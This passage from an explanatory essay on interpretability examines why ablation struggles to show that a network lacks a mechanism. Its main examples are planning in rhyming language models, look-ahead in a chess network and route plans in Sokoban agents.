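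A large loss after retraining is more informative because it suggests that networks trained that way can't easily learn a substitute for the component. But it doesn't show how an existing network uses that component.

### Training for less redundancy

Researchers might also avoid the problem by training models with fewer backups. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this with models of about 3 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. During training, each model predicted text both normally and with only a few selected attention and MLP units active in each layer. The model learned which units to select for each input, and training rewarded it for predicting well both ways. After training, the researchers removed the selection mechanism, which left an ordinary transformer.

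They then found the circuit for the IOI task with an automatic search that discards connections whose removal does little harm. The circuit had 79 connections in a normally trained model and between 30 and 70 in the eight self-ablating models. One of the two models whose circuits had only 30 connections predicted text somewhat worse than the normal model, with a perplexity of 6.58 compared with 5.73.

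Ferrao and colleagues interpret the smaller circuits as a sign that the models do the task in a more localised way. They may be right, but a smaller circuit doesn't necessarily have fewer backups. The search relies on ablation, so it tends to discard redundant connections, and a model with more redundancy could also end up with a smaller circuit. The training method might even encourage some redundancy, because it trains the selected units to do the task alone but doesn't stop the others from doing it too in normal runs. To find out whether the models have fewer backups, researchers would have to remove the main heads from both kinds of model and compare how much of the lost performance the remaining components restore.

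Another approach is to train a model with most of its weights set to zero, so that each component has few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits considerably more faithful than earlier ones of similar detail, but calls them "by no means maximally faithful". The researchers checked the circuits with mean ablation. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is correct. In early experiments, the researchers found it much harder to satisfy even one of this test's two conditions.

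## Can ablation show that a network does not plan?

A network plans if it works out future steps before acting. Whether a network plans matters for safety because, as Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues point out in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), an agent that takes a complicated series of actions towards a goal may get there in ways that are hard to anticipate. If a developer ablated the component most likely to hold a plan and nothing changed, that result would still fall far short of showing that the network doesn't plan.

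### What the claim covers

Researchers define planning in different ways. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires a language model to represent a future token at an earlier position, and this representation must influence all the tokens leading up to it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a game-playing agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Under either definition, a network that doesn't plan has no set of components that does this, in any form, on any relevant input. A single ablation tests much less:

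| | "This network doesn't plan" | One ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Every set of components in the network | One candidate |
| Kind of planning | Any | The kind the researcher had in mind |
| Inputs | Every relevant input | One set of inputs |
| Effects | Any effect of a plan on behaviour | One measure |

The plan may be somewhere that nobody thought to test. A backup may replace the component that the researcher removed, which can leave a sizeable chance that the mechanism exists, as the earlier calculation with invented backup rates showed. Or the plan may change in a way that the researcher's measure misses. This is a particular problem for planning, because a network that loses one plan can often reach the same goal with another.

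### When the plan changes but the line still rhymes

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The model could have improvised word by word, looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line, or planned by choosing the last word first and composing a line that leads to it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers expected improvisation and had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead.

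To look inside the model, the researchers trained a second network to imitate its MLP layers using 30 million features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" and changed the words leading up to it to fit.

"Habit" also rhymes with "grab it", so a researcher who scored only whether the second line rhymed would have recorded a success both before and after suppressing the "rabbit" features. That result would have suggested that the features do nothing, although suppressing them changed the last word and the words leading up to it. The two planned words are redundant when we measure whether the line rhymes, but not when we measure which word comes last.

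Lindsey and colleagues also injected planned words. When they added a feature for "green" at the line break, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Across 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases. This is much better evidence of planning than a drop in a score, because the model's behaviour changed to match the new plan.

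However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that their 30 million features may not include the planned words for the other poems, or that the model doesn't always plan. So although the model plans some of its rhymes, they couldn't tell whether it had improvised the others.

### Looking for the plan in other models

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for the same kind of plan in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Changing features at the line break made the injected word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, while the rhyme six words later stayed the same. If the models had planned the rhyme at the line break, the change would be expected to alter the rhyme instead.

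The test behind this null result could have missed a plan stored in other kinds of features, because Jacopin had chosen the features by looking at which words they promote. Jacopin therefore replaced the whole residual stream at the line break, at every layer, with the stream from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. This replaced everything the model stores at that position, including any backup and any unidentified features. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect on 1.4% of lines.

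That is good evidence that these models don't depend on a plan at the line break in these poems, but it doesn't rule out a plan that forms a few words later. The earlier rhyme word was also still in the text, so a model that stored a plan at the line break might have given the same result by attending to that word again from later positions. Jacopin calls the finding a boundary condition rather than a refutation.

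Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict information from a network's activations. In all three families, the probes could predict the coming rhyme at the line break. But patching the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme except in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the capacity to pass on the rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui conclude that the other models rely on the earlier rhyme word throughout the line.

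This is probably right about what those models need. It's less clear that the information at the line break is unused, because the rhyme word might make it redundant. To find out, researchers would have to alter both in the same run.

*What's the plan?* (2026) nevertheless reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including evidence that steering can change the rhyme. This range overlaps with the sizes at which the other two studies found no reliance on the line break. The studies use different interventions and criteria, so their conclusions may differ more over what counts as planning than over what the models do.

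### Look-ahead in a chess network

Planning is easier to study in games, because researchers know what the future steps should be. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. They tested the network without the search. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token and chooses a move in a single pass.

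They guessed that the network stores information about a future move on the squares involved in that move. The future move they studied was the player's next move after the opponent's reply. To test the guess, they made a small change to each chess position, such as removing a piece, and patched activations from the altered position into the normal run, one square and one layer at a time.

In layer 10, patching the square where this future move ends reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 comparison squares averaged 0.55.

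Jenner and colleagues also found a head in layer 12 that often carries information from the future square back to the square where the first move ends. They set only the attention weight for this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million in the network. The log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, but the effect was smaller in most puzzles.

Blocking a whole group of heads had a larger effect. Some of the network's heads follow the legal moves of one type of piece (22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks). On puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers stopped all the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the future square, except to the square where the piece had started. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

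The right intervention would have been enough on its own to find evidence of look-ahead here. Patching a square replaces everything the network has computed there so far, so it's a much broader intervention than ablating one head. The researchers also had to guess correctly where to look. Someone who tested only the connection in layer 12, on a handful of puzzles, could easily have missed the effect.

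The choice of positions also mattered. Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not, because simple rules of thumb may be enough for easier positions. Cruz later found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but its look-ahead varies greatly from position to position. A null result on one set of positions is therefore weak evidence about others.

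The network can look ahead correctly and still play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles and found look-ahead working much as usual. The late layers seemed to override it in favour of safer play. Steering the network away from safer play recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

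In one of these puzzles, zeroing the connection in layer 12 lowered the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network didn't choose that move before or after the ablation. A researcher who counted solved puzzles would have recorded no change, even though the ablation had removed most of look-ahead's contribution to the move's probability.

### Plans spread across a Sokoban board

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish, so planning helps. Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do.

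The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed a map of the agent's future route. To test whether the network used this map, the researchers built levels with a short route and a longer one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares along the short route, and a vector for the correct direction to those at the start of the long one.

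This table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the longer route, compared with adding vectors from untrained probes:

| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own path, untrained probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, untrained probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

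The researchers changed several squares at once, both discouraging the old plan and writing in a new one. When they left out the changes along the short route, the agent took the long route less often, especially when the plan was about the agent's own path. A single ablation would therefore have been a much weaker test. The probes could also read the plan in all three layers, so removing it from one layer might have left usable copies in the others.

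Taufeeque and colleagues used ablation on a network with the same basic design. It has 96 channels, each storing one number for every square. They identified 59 of these as path channels, which hold information about future movements. Erasing what all 59 had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also did the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

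If the loss from ablating all 59 channels were spread evenly, each channel would account for about 1%. The margin of error was 2.8%, so ablating one channel could easily have shown no detectable effect.

Choosing candidates with a probe can make this worse. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes for this network also picked up channels that only correlate with the plan. Changing the agent-movement channels themselves altered the agent's next action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% when researchers used a probe for the agent's movement instead. A researcher who used only the probe might have concluded that this part of the plan had little influence.

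They also found something close to preemption. When a box had two equally good routes to its target, both were about equally active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the two routes, both stayed active. Deleting only the stronger route early on would presumably let the other take over, and the agent would still solve the level.

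How much time a network has can also affect whether its planning is visible. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the tempting first push blocks a corridor and makes the level impossible. The agent solved none of them when it had to move at once, but it solved the vast majority when it was made to wait a few steps first. As with GPT-2 small's arithmetic, an ablation without the wait couldn't have lowered the score.

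### More than one circuit can pass the tests

Instead of ablating a suspected plan, a researcher might try to explain the behaviour without one. Suppose someone found a circuit in Claude that chooses a rhyme only at the end of the line, and this circuit still produced "rabbit" with the rest of the model ablated. This would show that the circuit can produce the rhyme without a plan, but not that the intact model improvises.

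Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show why this doesn't follow. They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. At that size, they could test every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. On average, a circuit's activations fit 536 different interpretations as a set of logic gates.

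They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The researchers swapped activations between inputs to look for groups of neurons that behaved like the steps of each algorithm. Both algorithms got a perfect score, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

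The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one interpretation.

These figures probably overstate the number of really different mechanisms, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection. Méloux and colleagues also accept that language models might not have the same problem, but they think anyone who believes this should explain why it would disappear in larger networks.

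The model with the imaginary rhyming circuit might also contain another circuit that plans the word and passes the same test. Removing the known circuit from the intact model (a completeness test) could reveal the second one. But even if the rhyme disappeared, a second circuit might exist and share components with the first.

Likewise, finding a circuit that plans doesn't exclude another that improvises. The best evidence from the rhyming and Sokoban studies avoids part of this problem. Researchers changed the model's representation of a future word or route, and the model then produced the new word or took the new route. This supports the claim that the representation guides later behaviour, even if several algorithms could describe how the network computes that representation.

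### When absence can be supported

Ablation can provide good support for a claim of absence if the claim is narrow enough. The XOR network has six hidden neurons, so there are only 63 ways to remove one or more of them. A researcher could test each way on all four input combinations, in 252 runs, and record the exact outputs. If removing a certain neuron never changed the output, whatever other neurons were missing, it would be reasonable to conclude that the neuron plays no part in computing XOR.

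This test would have found component *a* in all three toy models from earlier, though its result would still depend on the replacement value.

Researchers cannot feasibly test every set of components, even in GPT-2 small, but they can sometimes replace everything at one site, as Jacopin did. This accounts for any unknown candidates and backups at that site. It also lets them state how large an effect the test could have missed. For example, if a replacement has no effect on 300 randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95% confident that it would affect fewer than about 1% of prompts of that kind. If it affected 1% of them, the chance of seeing no effect in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

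A null result is also stronger evidence if the researcher shows that the test can detect planning where it exists. Ma and Rui's patching experiment found an effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, so the near-zero effects in the other models are unlikely to come from a method that never works.

A developer could use such results to argue that a particular model doesn't rely on a plan at the line break when it writes a certain kind of couplet. To argue that the model doesn't plan at all, they would need similar evidence for other positions, tasks and kinds of plan. Evidence from a smaller model wouldn't be enough, because tests of only the smaller Gemma-3 models would have missed the plan in the largest one.
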